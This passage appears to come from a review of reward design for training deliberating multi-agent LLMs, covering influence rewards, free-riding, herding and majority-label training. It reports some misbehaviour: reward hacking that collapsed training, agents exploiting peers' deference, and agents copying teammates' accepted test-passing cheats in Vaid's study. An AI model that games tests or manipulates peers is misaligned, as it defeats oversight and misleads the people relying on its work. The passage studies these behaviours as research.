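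This needs no new responses, because the model only rescores text it has already written. But each message has only one continuation, and the result may depend on its exact wording. The trainer therefore uses a small model to group messages with nearly the same meaning across all sampled exchanges, and gives each message its group's average. The paper calls the measure Shapley-inspired, but it averages over similar messages rather than over smaller teams.

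Once both agents contributed, exchanges grew longer, and the reasoner could get stuck on its own early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues taught it to write a restart marker, after which it discards its earlier work and begins again from the planner's instructions. It first learned this by imitating examples in which planted errors were followed by a restart. To score a restart during reinforcement learning, they hid the reasoner's earlier outputs and checked whether the final answer became more or less probable.

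| Final answer | More probable with earlier work hidden | Less probable |
|---|---|---|
| right | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | −1 | +1 |

The trainer standardizes the influence and restart scores, multiplies each by 0.1, and adds them to the usual advantage for the final answer. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 78.4% on MATH500 in the influence experiment and 78.6% in the main results. The table gives average percent accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

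| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | One agent trained alone | Pair trained with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.63 | 42.62 | 45.70 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 50.24 | 51.97 | 55.08 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 57.24 | 58.05 | 62.49 |

Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version. The last column shows the unweighted average across the four benchmarks.

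| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 | 50.0 |
| Without the restart reward | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 | 47.2 |
| With division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 | 45.0 |
| Without the influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 | 43.6 |

Removing the influence reward lowered scores the most. AIME24 and AMC23 are small, so the differences there are only one to four problems, but the score on OlympiadBench also fell, by 7 points. These results have no error margins.

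Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, scoring every turn with a separate model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task. Another possible cause is that the printed formula adds the score to the importance ratio, which corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the text, rather than to the advantage.

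### Influence has no direction

Influence measures how much a message changes what comes next, but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose an agent is equally likely to send either of two messages. A peer answers correctly 90% of the time after one message and 10% after the other.

| Message | Peer's accuracy after reading it | Influence | Change from the average accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
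| Helpful | 90% | 0.37 | +40 points |
| Misleading | 10% | 0.37 | −40 points |

The influence column uses the measure from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who first trained agents on such a reward. Agent k earns

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(a_j \mid a_k, s) \,\big\|\, p(a_j \mid s) \,\big],$$

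in addition to its reward from the game. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between two probability distributions. Here it compares what agent j is likely to do after seeing k's action with what j would do on average over the actions k might have taken.

The influence reward worked well in two games about sharing apples. In one of them, an agent learned to move only when it was chasing an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They expect no such problem with messages, because the listener learns only from the game's reward and can ignore whatever doesn't help it. In one game, agents learned to communicate best when influence was the only reward for their messages.

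That defence depends on listeners that have learned whom to ignore. The local term trains this, since an agent that gives up a right answer loses 1. But language models start with habits of deference that have little to do with the argument they are reading. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that a stated track record shifted the answers of all three models they tested, and that the same text had a different effect when they attributed it to the model reading it instead of another agent. An influence reward would encourage agents to exploit such habits until the listeners had unlearned them. The full-weight reward for a right final answer limits the damage in Zhang and colleagues' method.

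The trainer can avoid the problem by distinguishing helpful influence from harmful influence. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures a message's effect by re-running the exchange, then checks whether the message corrected the receiver or reinforced an error that both agents shared. A group term computed from a re-run makes a similar distinction for the whole group, because it is positive only if the agent improved the decision. Rewarding activity regardless of whether it is useful can even create idle agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a coordinating agent whose reward includes a bonus for parallel work, which leads it to start sub-agents that have nothing useful to do.

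### How MAPoRL rewards influence

MAPoRL, the discussion-training method of Park and colleagues, gives influence a direction by using a verifier's estimates of correctness. If $V_{i,t}$ is the verifier's score for agent i's answer in turn t, and $\bar{V}_t$ is the average score of all the agents in that turn, the reward is

$$R_{i,t} = \frac{V_{i,t} + \sum_{t' > t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \bar{V}_{t'}}{\sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{t'-t}}.$$

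An agent therefore earns more if everyone's later answers are better, but the formula doesn't subtract what would have happened without the agent. If one turn remains and γ is 1, an agent whose answer scores 0 still receives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 when all the agents go on to find the right answer, even if none used its message. As with a shared reward, the extra amount is noise and does not push the agent in the wrong direction.

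Park and colleagues also tried giving an agent a bonus for changing the majority answer. The size of the bonus depends on whether the agent's own answer was right before the majority changed.

| Majority's answer | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | $+\beta_1$ | $+\beta_0$ |
| right → wrong | $-\beta_1$ | $-\beta_0$ |

The amount $\beta_0$ rewards wrong answers that contain something useful, which neither the local term nor a recount of votes can do. But the rule doesn't check whether the agent caused the change, so when one agent persuades the majority, an agent that contributed nothing also gets a bonus.

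With $\beta_0$ set to 2, good changes minus bad ones rose by only about 0.3% of all cases, whether the agent had been right or wrong. Park and colleagues report a 17.2% improvement and credit it to useful wrong answers. But two columns in their results table seem to be swapped, and the 17.2% matches the cases where the agent had been right.

MAPoRL also made copying easy. Each agent saw the verifier's score next to every response, with a note that the scores were generally reliable, and the verifier judged 91% of GSM8K solutions correctly. An agent that couldn't judge reasoning at all could have done well by adopting the highest-scoring answer. But copying can't explain all of the improvement. In one printed example, three agents first answered 2, 12 and 4, and after training-style discussion all three gave the right answer, 8, which none of them could have copied.

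### Tests for idle agents

The simplest test is to blank an agent's messages and see whether the group does worse. This can overstate or understate the agent's contribution. Zhang and Emu (2026) showed this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using pairs of models that exchange internal representations instead of text. They compared the real message with no message and with one the sender had produced for a different problem. The table gives changes in accuracy for Qwen3-4B, in percentage points.

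| Benchmark | Real message instead of none | Another problem's message instead of none | Real message instead of another problem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the message's apparent contribution remained when the message was about the wrong problem. On GSM8K, blanking the message made the sender look useless, because the harm from receiving any message offset the benefit of its content. A trainer working with text can run the same comparison by substituting the agent's message from another question. Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver had written for itself using the same amount of computation, which tests whether a second agent is necessary.

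Like any leave-one-out measure, blanking also makes two agents look idle if they supply the same correct argument. Blanking them together reveals the mistake, but doesn't show whether a redundant agent is lazy or has capable peers.

Another option is to swap a trained agent for its untrained version and leave the others unchanged. If the group does just as well, training has not made that agent more useful to it. Redundancy can hide an improvement here too, and partners that have adapted to the trained agent's habits may do worse with an unfamiliar style, which exaggerates the trained agent's value. Qu and colleagues instead swapped in partners from other training runs. Two free-riders from different runs do badly together because each waits for the other. The researchers ran a similar check on debating language models, pairing a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with an untuned Llama partner.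 The Qwen model scored 67.3% after training with their method and 58.8% after standard training. That shows better tolerance of a weak partner but not necessarily less free-riding, since an agent can rely too much on its partner's answers without being idle.

Comparing solo with team accuracy takes little effort and would have revealed ReMA's problem, since one agent trained alone beat the pair. Solo scores also help separate better collaboration from better individual skill, as they did for Park and colleagues, whose agents improved only in discussion. But an agent that does well alone may still contribute nothing in a team. A team can also beat its members just by voting, even if no agent reads what the others write.

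None of these comparisons detects copying, because an agent that copies has the right answer and may appear active. Batra and colleagues tested for copying by interrupting agents that were about to change their answers. They forced each agent to answer as soon as it had read its peers' messages, before it had written any reasoning. Agents in the comparison group had the same number of rounds, but each saw only its own earlier responses.

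| Model | New answer already fixed after reading peers | Already fixed when reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many cases, then, the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers' responses justifies a choice it has already made. The agent may have copied that choice, or it may have weighed the arguments while reading them. The trainer can check by showing the agent only its peers' final answers. If it changes its answer just as often without their reasoning, it is probably following the answers alone.

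Tracking each agent's influence throughout training gives the earliest warning of free-riding, as the reasoner's decline in ReMA showed. One way to measure a message's influence is to block the model's attention to it. This removed essentially all of the influence in Llama and Gemma, but left about a fifth in Qwen3.5-9B, because 24 of that model's 32 layers carry information forward in another way. Deleting the message from the text and rerunning the model avoids this error. A fall in influence may be harmless if the peers have learned to solve the problems themselves, so the trainer should check it on questions that the peers get wrong without help.

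## Herding and the weight between the two terms

An agent that copies a peer can do more harm than one that does nothing. When several agents copy the same peer, they also copy its mistakes, and the vote can no longer correct them. The local term rewards an agent for adopting a more accurate peer's answer, while the group term penalizes it for any accuracy the vote loses as a result. Whether the combined reward encourages copying depends on the weight between the terms and on what the other agents already do.

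### A leader and two followers

Suppose A, B and C answer a yes-or-no question. A, the leader, is right 70% of the time, and B and C are each right 65% of the time, all independently. B and C read A's answer but not each other's, and each then keeps its own answer or copies A's. They can't judge A's reasoning, but they have learned that A is more likely to be right. The trainer computes the group term by vote deletion and breaks ties with a coin flip.

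If everyone keeps its own answer, the group is right with probability

$$0.7\,(1 - 0.35^2) + 0.3 \times 0.65^2 = 0.741.$$

If B copies A, the two always agree and outvote C, so the group decision is simply A's answer.

| C's choice | B's choice | B's accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its own | keeps its own | 65% | 74.1% |
| keeps its own | copies A | 70% | 70% |
| copies A | keeps its own | 65% | 70% |
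| copies A | copies A | 70% | 70% |

When B switches from answering independently to copying, its local term rises by 0.05 and its group term falls by 0.041. The group term falls by as much as the group's accuracy because the result without B doesn't depend on what B does. At equal weights, B gains 0.009 overall, so training pushes it to copy. Preventing this requires a group-term weight w such that 0.041w > 0.05, or w above about 1.22.

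Once B copies, C's vote never changes the decision, so C gains 0.05 by copying too, whatever the weight. If both copy, an agent that returns to its own answer alone changes no decision and loses 0.05. Herding therefore persists at any weight, although the group would gain 4.1 points if both returned to their own answers together. If C keeps its own answer in a share y of deliberations, B gains from independence only if 0.041wy > 0.05, where w is the weight, so at a weight of 2, y must exceed 61%. A high weight can keep independent agents from copying, but it can't make agents independent if they begin training as habitual copiers.

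The Shapley value doesn't discourage copying. When both followers copy, each agent's value is 0.233, and a follower that goes back to answering independently while the other keeps copying drops to 0.208. When both followers are independent, one that starts copying raises its value from 0.2345 to 0.2458. The Shapley value combines an agent's own correctness with its leave-one-out term, and this group term gets a weight of only two thirds.

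These numbers depend heavily on how good the leader is. The table changes A's accuracy and leaves everything else alone.

| Leader's accuracy | Independent vote | Follower's local gain from copying | Group's loss | Weight needed to stop copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 72.7% | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 74.1% | 0.050 | 0.041 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 76.4% | 0.100 | 0.014 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 78.7% | 0.150 | −0.014 | none: copying helps the group |

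At equal weights, followers start to copy once the leader's accuracy passes 69.4%. Above 77.5%, the leader alone is more accurate than the vote, and the group should follow it. Between these two points, the reward trains agents to copy when they shouldn't. A very large weight would give independent agents the right incentive in every row, but would leave them little to learn from whenever their peers agree. A trainer who standardizes the two terms separately for each question overrides the chosen weight.

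### Information cascades

Economists call this pattern an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in 1992. People choose one after another, and each person has a private clue and can see the earlier choices. At some point the earlier choices outweigh any single clue, so the next person ignores their own clue and follows. Later people learn nothing new from that choice, and they follow for the same reason.

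*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the condition exactly. Let b be the public belief, meaning the probability that everyone assigns to one answer after seeing the choices so far, and let q be the accuracy of the next agent's private clue. The agent's choice reveals its clue only while

$$1 - q \le b \le q.$$

Outside that range the agent chooses the same answer whatever its clue, the public belief stops moving, and learning ends.

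In the example, A's answer alone moves the public belief to 70%. B and C have clues of 65% accuracy, so the belief is already out of range and the cascade begins with the second agent. If every agent had 65% accuracy, two matching choices in a row would be enough. They move the belief to

$$\frac{0.65^2}{0.65^2 + 0.35^2} = 77.5\%,$$

where it stays however many agents join. A long queue of such agents therefore settles on the right answer 77.5% of the time. An independent vote of nine already reaches 82.8%, and more voters raise that further.

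Each person in these models acts rationally, maximizing their own chance of being right, and the local term trains an agent to do the same. The group term is the part of the reward that penalizes an agent for keeping its clue out of the vote, but in a cascade it is zero because no single agent can change the outcome.

### How often models give up right answers

How models behave before this training determines whether it starts near independence or near herding. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that scripted peers had given a different answer. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to the peers' wrong one.

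| Peers | MMLU | GPQA (hard science) | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Unanimous wrong group of four | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses. But when the group unanimously disagreed, models still dropped 14.7% of the MMLU answers they had kept against one wrong peer. Models conformed most when they could not check an answer themselves, and their size made no difference. Peers who said they were certain persuaded them less than peers who just stated the answer.

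Scripted peers are always unanimous or nearly so, and a model may also change its answer without seeing any peers' answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this second effect in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again with and without seeing its peers' answers. Without them, 37% of the answers changed. Among the copies that kept their answer without peers, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose.

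Of those 960 adoptions, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. Much depended on which answers were available, since 49% of the steady copies that were wrong had no correct peer to learn from. Conformity in live discussion is common but far from purely harmful, which is a reason for a reward to count corrected and introduced errors separately from other changes.

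Conformity compounds when agents act in sequence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of up to 1,440 agents recommend songs from a list of 48, judging by titles and lyrics. In some populations, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In all 13 models, seeing these counts moved recommendations away from what agents chose independently, and parallel populations ended up with different hits. In the human experiment that inspired the design, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently in 15 of 16 populations. The language models did not reliably correct themselves in this way. However, the task had no right answer, and the agents couldn't argue with one another.

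Agents also copy their teammates' behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked each as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record held only honest work and 94% when it showed an accepted cheat. The main results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied widely across models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

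The label mattered, but rejection only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, or may learn from the record a method that passes. Either could happen in a deliberation that shows agents a score beside each peer's answer, as MAPoRL does. If the scorer approves a bad answer, that approval may lead other agents to adopt it.

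An agent that yields may still hold its own view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that agents still represented their original premise after giving in to a unanimous majority. If so, the agent still has the clue that a cascade hides, and a suitable incentive might lead the agent to share it.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion doesn't usually make up for conformity. They introduced the model that Liu and colleagues' analysis builds on. In it, agents add weight to each answer a peer gives, and the paper proves that discussion leaves their expected belief in the right answer unchanged. The theorem holds only if the peers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself.

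In the leader example, the condition fails for B because A is more accurate. B's expected belief therefore rises, and the local term rewards that rise. The group's vote still gets worse because B's answer now repeats A's, and a theorem about one agent's belief does not cover this effect.

Choi and colleagues also compared voting with discussion on seven benchmarks, with five agents each.

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of discussion |
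|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and discussion comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. Without that benchmark, voting averages 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead on the other six benchmarks.

To see how much discussion could improve accuracy in principle, Choi and colleagues locked each answer as soon as it was right. With Qwen and five rounds, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%. A real system couldn't do this without knowing the answers, but the gain shows that agents often produce a right answer and then abandon it. Another rule, which needs no answer key, has agents keep any answer that matches the current majority. It reached 76.3% after two rounds, preventing most of the damage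 from discussion but not beating a plain vote.

Several replies accept the theorem and dispute how far it applies. Liu and colleagues, whose agents also judge the reasoning they read, put a number on the gain. If that judgement favours the right answer by δ more than the agent's existing belief does, the expected belief rises by

$$\frac{\delta}{S + C},$$

where S is the total weight of the agent's beliefs so far and C the weight it adds in each round. S grows every round, so a constant δ produces smaller and smaller gains. Meanwhile the answers grow more alike. With a correlation of ρ between voters, N agents carry the weight of only

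$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones in their bound on the vote's error. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. This would explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two and then declines.

Ye and colleagues trained a network to choose what each agent reads, and they present it as evidence that discussion helps. They gave plain voting extra samples to bring its compute closer to that of discussion. Their system beat the best vote by 4.2 points on MATH-Hard, 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.16 on MMLU-Pro, with 100 test questions in each set. The first two leads are worth taking seriously, but the difference on MMLU-Pro is too small to count as a lead.

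Hao and colleagues found that exchanging full reasoning did not improve the group decision in their setting. Compared with letting each agent reconsider alone, it raised individual accuracy on disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9%, but majority-vote accuracy over all questions was 77.35% either way. The exchange also used 57% more tokens.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. Having done so, it adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own view may instead reconsider when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this leads to the right answer. A correct minority can then grow only if

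$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, discussion can overturn a wrong majority as long as agents withhold less than 55% of their dissent. If a rises to 0.9, the limit drops to 40%.

They estimated these rates for nine models on tasks that split the clues among the agents, comparing each agent's public answer with one it gave in a separate query that promised privacy. The gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose above the threshold, and this trend was clear on three of four benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain. Forcing every agent to go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain. Forcing every agent to give its private answer in public helped only one of four models, because the other three were already doing so.

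Switching off step-by-step reasoning also increased the gain, because reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily and shared mainly the clues that supported their own choice. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite on mathematics and physical science, where reasoning before answering made models better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent can solve a mathematics problem on its own, but reasoning with half the clues missing can make it confident in a wrong answer.

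How a group reaches agreement is some evidence of whether the agreement is right. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score a discussion on four properties: whether agents revise for stated reasons, whether they respond to one another, whether influence is spread out, and whether agreement comes gradually. Better scores were associated with correct final answers, particularly when a group started with a wrong majority and recovered. In the leader example, a round in which both peers copy A gets the worst possible scores for spread of influence and gradual agreement, but so does a round in which A persuades them both with a sound proof. On multiple-choice questions, an agent even counts as responsive for switching to a more popular answer. The scores can therefore flag possible herding, but someone still has to check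 why the agents changed their answers.

### Conformity that a reward produces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from released models with fixed weights. It shows that agents tend strongly to conform even before they are trained with a two-part reward, so by the arithmetic above they may start on the wrong side of the threshold. This evidence doesn't establish that the reward would make them conform more.

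The evidence on that point is thinner and indirect. Park and colleagues' incentive for siding with a correct majority halved breakages, so a reward can make an agent more inclined to side with the majority. Under a shared reward, ReMA's reasoner learned to repeat what the planner had written. Neither experiment tested whether the local term alone makes independent agents copy others. A trainer could test this directly by training the same group at several weights and recording, on questions the strongest agent initially gets wrong, how often final answers match its first answer.

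### What each remedy changes

The table compares the remedies using the leader example. It shows B's net gain from copying when the two terms have equal weight. A positive number means training pushes B towards copying.

| Change to the example | C keeps its own answer | C copies A |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.009 | +0.050 |
| Local term pays only for the first answer | −0.041 | 0 |
| Followers improve from 65% to 68% | −0.047 | +0.020 |
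| B can't tell which peer is the leader | −0.041 | +0.025 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for being right when both peers are wrong | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| Agents' errors coincide on a quarter of questions | +0.032 | +0.050 |

If the local term rewards B only for the answer it wrote before reading anyone else's, copying later adds nothing to B's local reward and still lowers its group reward by 0.041. B then does better by staying independent at any positive weight. In an existing herd, B is indifferent between copying and answering independently, so the reward neither maintains the herd nor breaks it up. However, the local term no longer rewards corrections, which are the main reason to deliberate. Liu and colleagues reward both first and revised answers, which preserves the incentive to correct mistakes. The incentive to copy remains, but it can shrink because better first answers narrow the gap to the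 leader. With followers at 68%, the weight needed to prevent copying falls from 1.22 to 0.30.

B copies A because A is the better agent, so hiding how many agents support each answer changes nothing. Hiding who wrote each answer keeps B from identifying A's. If B then copies one of its two peers at random, it gains only 0.025 and the group loses 0.066.

Vote counts matter for a different kind of copying, in which an agent joins its two peers whenever they agree. This raises B's accuracy from 65% to 74.1%, a bigger gain than from copying the leader. It never changes the group decision, so the group term can't discourage it at any weight. It does harm in later rounds, when no dissenter remains to overturn a wrong majority. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues supports hiding counts, because the populations that didn't see them stayed close to stable, independent preferences. But in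 a group of three whose members read each other's answers in full, any agent can count the votes itself. Liu and colleagues avoid this by showing each competing answer only once.

**Rewarding correct dissent** is the only change in the table that makes it worthwhile for an agent to leave a herd. If A and C agree and B answers for itself, B is right while they are wrong in 19.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.65), so a bonus above 0.26 outweighs the local loss of 0.05. Once B has left, the same bonus makes it worthwhile for C to leave too.

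The bonus has to be one-sided. If the trainer also subtracts it whenever B is wrong and the others are right, which happens in 24.5% of cases, dissenting again earns less than conforming. A one-sided bonus could also reward an agent for always contradicting the leader. Such an agent would be right 30% of the time and collect the bonus each time it was, but it would earn more than an honest, independent agent only if the bonus exceeded 3.3. In theory, this leaves a wide range of workable bonuses, from 0.26 to 3.3, but the bonus that Park and colleagues gave for correct dissent did not increase it. Agents that can't find the right answer alone can't respond to a bonus for it.

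Hussain and Nielbo's results give a reason not to encourage dissent regardless of whether it is right. They tried five prompts that asked for an immediate answer and aimed to make models firmer or more careful. Each prompt that clearly protected right answers also made models reject corrections. On MMLU, the strongest published prompt saved 7.9% of right answers from a wrong group but blocked 15.3% of corrections from a right group. The prompt raises accuracy overall only if agents are right against a wrong group more than about twice as often as they are wrong against a right group. In the leader example, B is right against a wrong group in 7% of deliberations and wrong against a right group in 16%.

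The 74.1% accuracy for independent voting assumes that agents err independently, which copies of one model rarely do. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions B and C are always right or wrong together, and A is right whenever they are right. Each agent's accuracy stays the same, but the independent vote's drops to 71.8%. Copying now lowers the group's accuracy by only 0.018, and preventing it takes a weight of 2.7. When agents have different weaknesses, copying lowers the group's accuracy more, so the group term penalizes it more.

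Different models may also defer to each other less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 6.9% when they were labelled as another model family, and 16.4% when they were labelled as the same family. The increase with the same-family label could be due to chance. Only the labels differed in this test. Because the peers were always wrong, the models may discount correct answers labelled as another family's just as heavily. Asking the models to reason first lowered the adoption rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7%.

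Since one agent in a herd can't improve the group's decision by itself, a trainer might credit B and C jointly by comparing the full group with A alone. If both return to their own answers, the group's accuracy rises from 70% to 74.1% and the pair's credit rises by 0.041. But neither follower controls A's answer, which is the baseline, so the joint credit gives each of them the same average update as an ordinary group term. That update doesn't encourage B to stop copying as long as C always copies.

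The trainer can make both agents try independence in the same runs, for example by hiding A's answer from both of them in a random half of the deliberations. Comparing the two halves then reveals a 4.1-point improvement that changing either agent alone would not. However, each follower loses 0.05 on the local term and gains only 0.041 from the group improvement, so equal weights still favour herding. The agents will prefer independence only if the group term's weight is more than 1.22 times the local term's.

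## When correctness cannot be checked

Both parts of the reward depend on a known right answer. Many questions worth discussing have none, so some trainers treat the group's majority answer as correct, and others use another model to grade the work.

### The majority answer as the label

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) includes a discussion in which three copies of an untrained model work out when travellers must leave home for an 8:00 pm flight. The travellers must check in two hours early and need an hour to reach the terminal, so they have to leave by 5:00 pm. The agents first answered 7:00, 9:00 and 5:00. After reading one another's reasoning, the first agent switched to 9:00 and the others kept their answers, so the group chose 9:00 by two votes to one. The table applies the two-part reward to this discussion,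 using vote deletion and scoring ties as one half.

| Agent's answers | Local term, true answer | Group term, true answer | Local term, majority label | Group term, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 → 9:00 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 9:00 → 9:00 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 5:00 → 5:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the majority answer as the label, the agent that switched from one wrong answer to another earns the most. The agent that was right throughout earns nothing, though it would have earned +1 by switching to the majority answer. The local term therefore rewards joining the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

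The group term also stops measuring correctness. The full group always scores 1 because its decision is the label. In a yes-or-no vote among an odd number of agents, the term doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. If the others split evenly, the agent's answer becomes the label, and it earns +0.5 whichever answer it gives. Otherwise, its vote doesn't change the decision and it earns 0. On average, the term therefore provides no training signal for an agent's final vote and only adds noise.

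Using a majority label causes more trouble when the group term is computed by re-running the discussion without the agent. Suppose an agent talks two peers out of the right answer and into a wrong one. The agent gets −1 if scored against the true answer but +1 if scored against the majority label, because the label is now the wrong answer and the group doesn't reach it in the re-run. The group term then rewards the agent for changing the group's answer, whether the change is right or wrong.

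### Training on the outcome of a debate

Samanta and colleagues use majority labels more simply, without dividing credit among the agents. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model deliberate and revise their responses once. The trainer then sorts the final responses into those that match the majority and those that don't.

They compared four ways of training on this split. The first trains the model to imitate the majority's responses. The second is GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching the stored majority answer. The other two, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and KTO, make majority responses more likely and dissenting ones less likely. DPO compares responses in pairs, while KTO takes them one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of the group decision for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 1,500 questions from each dataset and tested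 on 500.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 74.0% | 44.6% |
| Imitation | 34.1% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 45.9% | 81.5% | 57.3% |
| KTO | 53.9% | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| DPO | 59.7% | 81.9% | 69.3% |

DPO also raised the accuracy of single responses on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0%. Some of this improvement comes from more responses finishing within the experiments' 256-token limit. For a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%, while the share of unanimous decisions rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the token limit.

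True and majority labels gave similar results. With GRPO training, the Llama model's group decisions reached 48.6% accuracy on MATH using true labels and 44.8% using majority labels. On GSM8K, they reached 83.2% using true labels and 84.2% using majority labels.

Labels from the debate usually worked better than labels from a vote over first responses. On MATH, DPO on debate outcomes improved the Llama model's single responses by 17.1 points. Training on first-round majorities improved them by 7.5 points with GRPO and 3.7 with DPO. For the small Qwen model, GRPO on first-round majorities did slightly better than the debate version. The debate version also puts the peers' responses into the training prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better labels.

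### When majority labels are good enough

More votes don't always produce a better label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss it. Extra votes reduce only the second kind of error. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, going from three independent votes to nine cuts the chance of a wrong label from 35% to 27%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same change raises that chance from 65% to 73%. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so labels are least reliable on the questions where agents have the most to learn.

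*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared training updates directly and found that wrong labels can still do surprisingly little damage. Each update combines hundreds of questions, and a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Errors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. Flipping 30% of true labels at random left the expected direction of the update intact, but flipping 20% by a rule based on response length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the true-label update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Majority labels behaved like the random flips, with a similarity of about 1 in all five models tested.

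Even so, training on true labels produced a better group. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority labels raised the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Training on majority labels mainly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, which helps a single response much more than a vote.

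These results come from independent samples. Deliberating agents could develop a habit, such as deferring to the most confident peer on every question. The resulting errors would be in the same direction, so larger batches wouldn't cancel them out.

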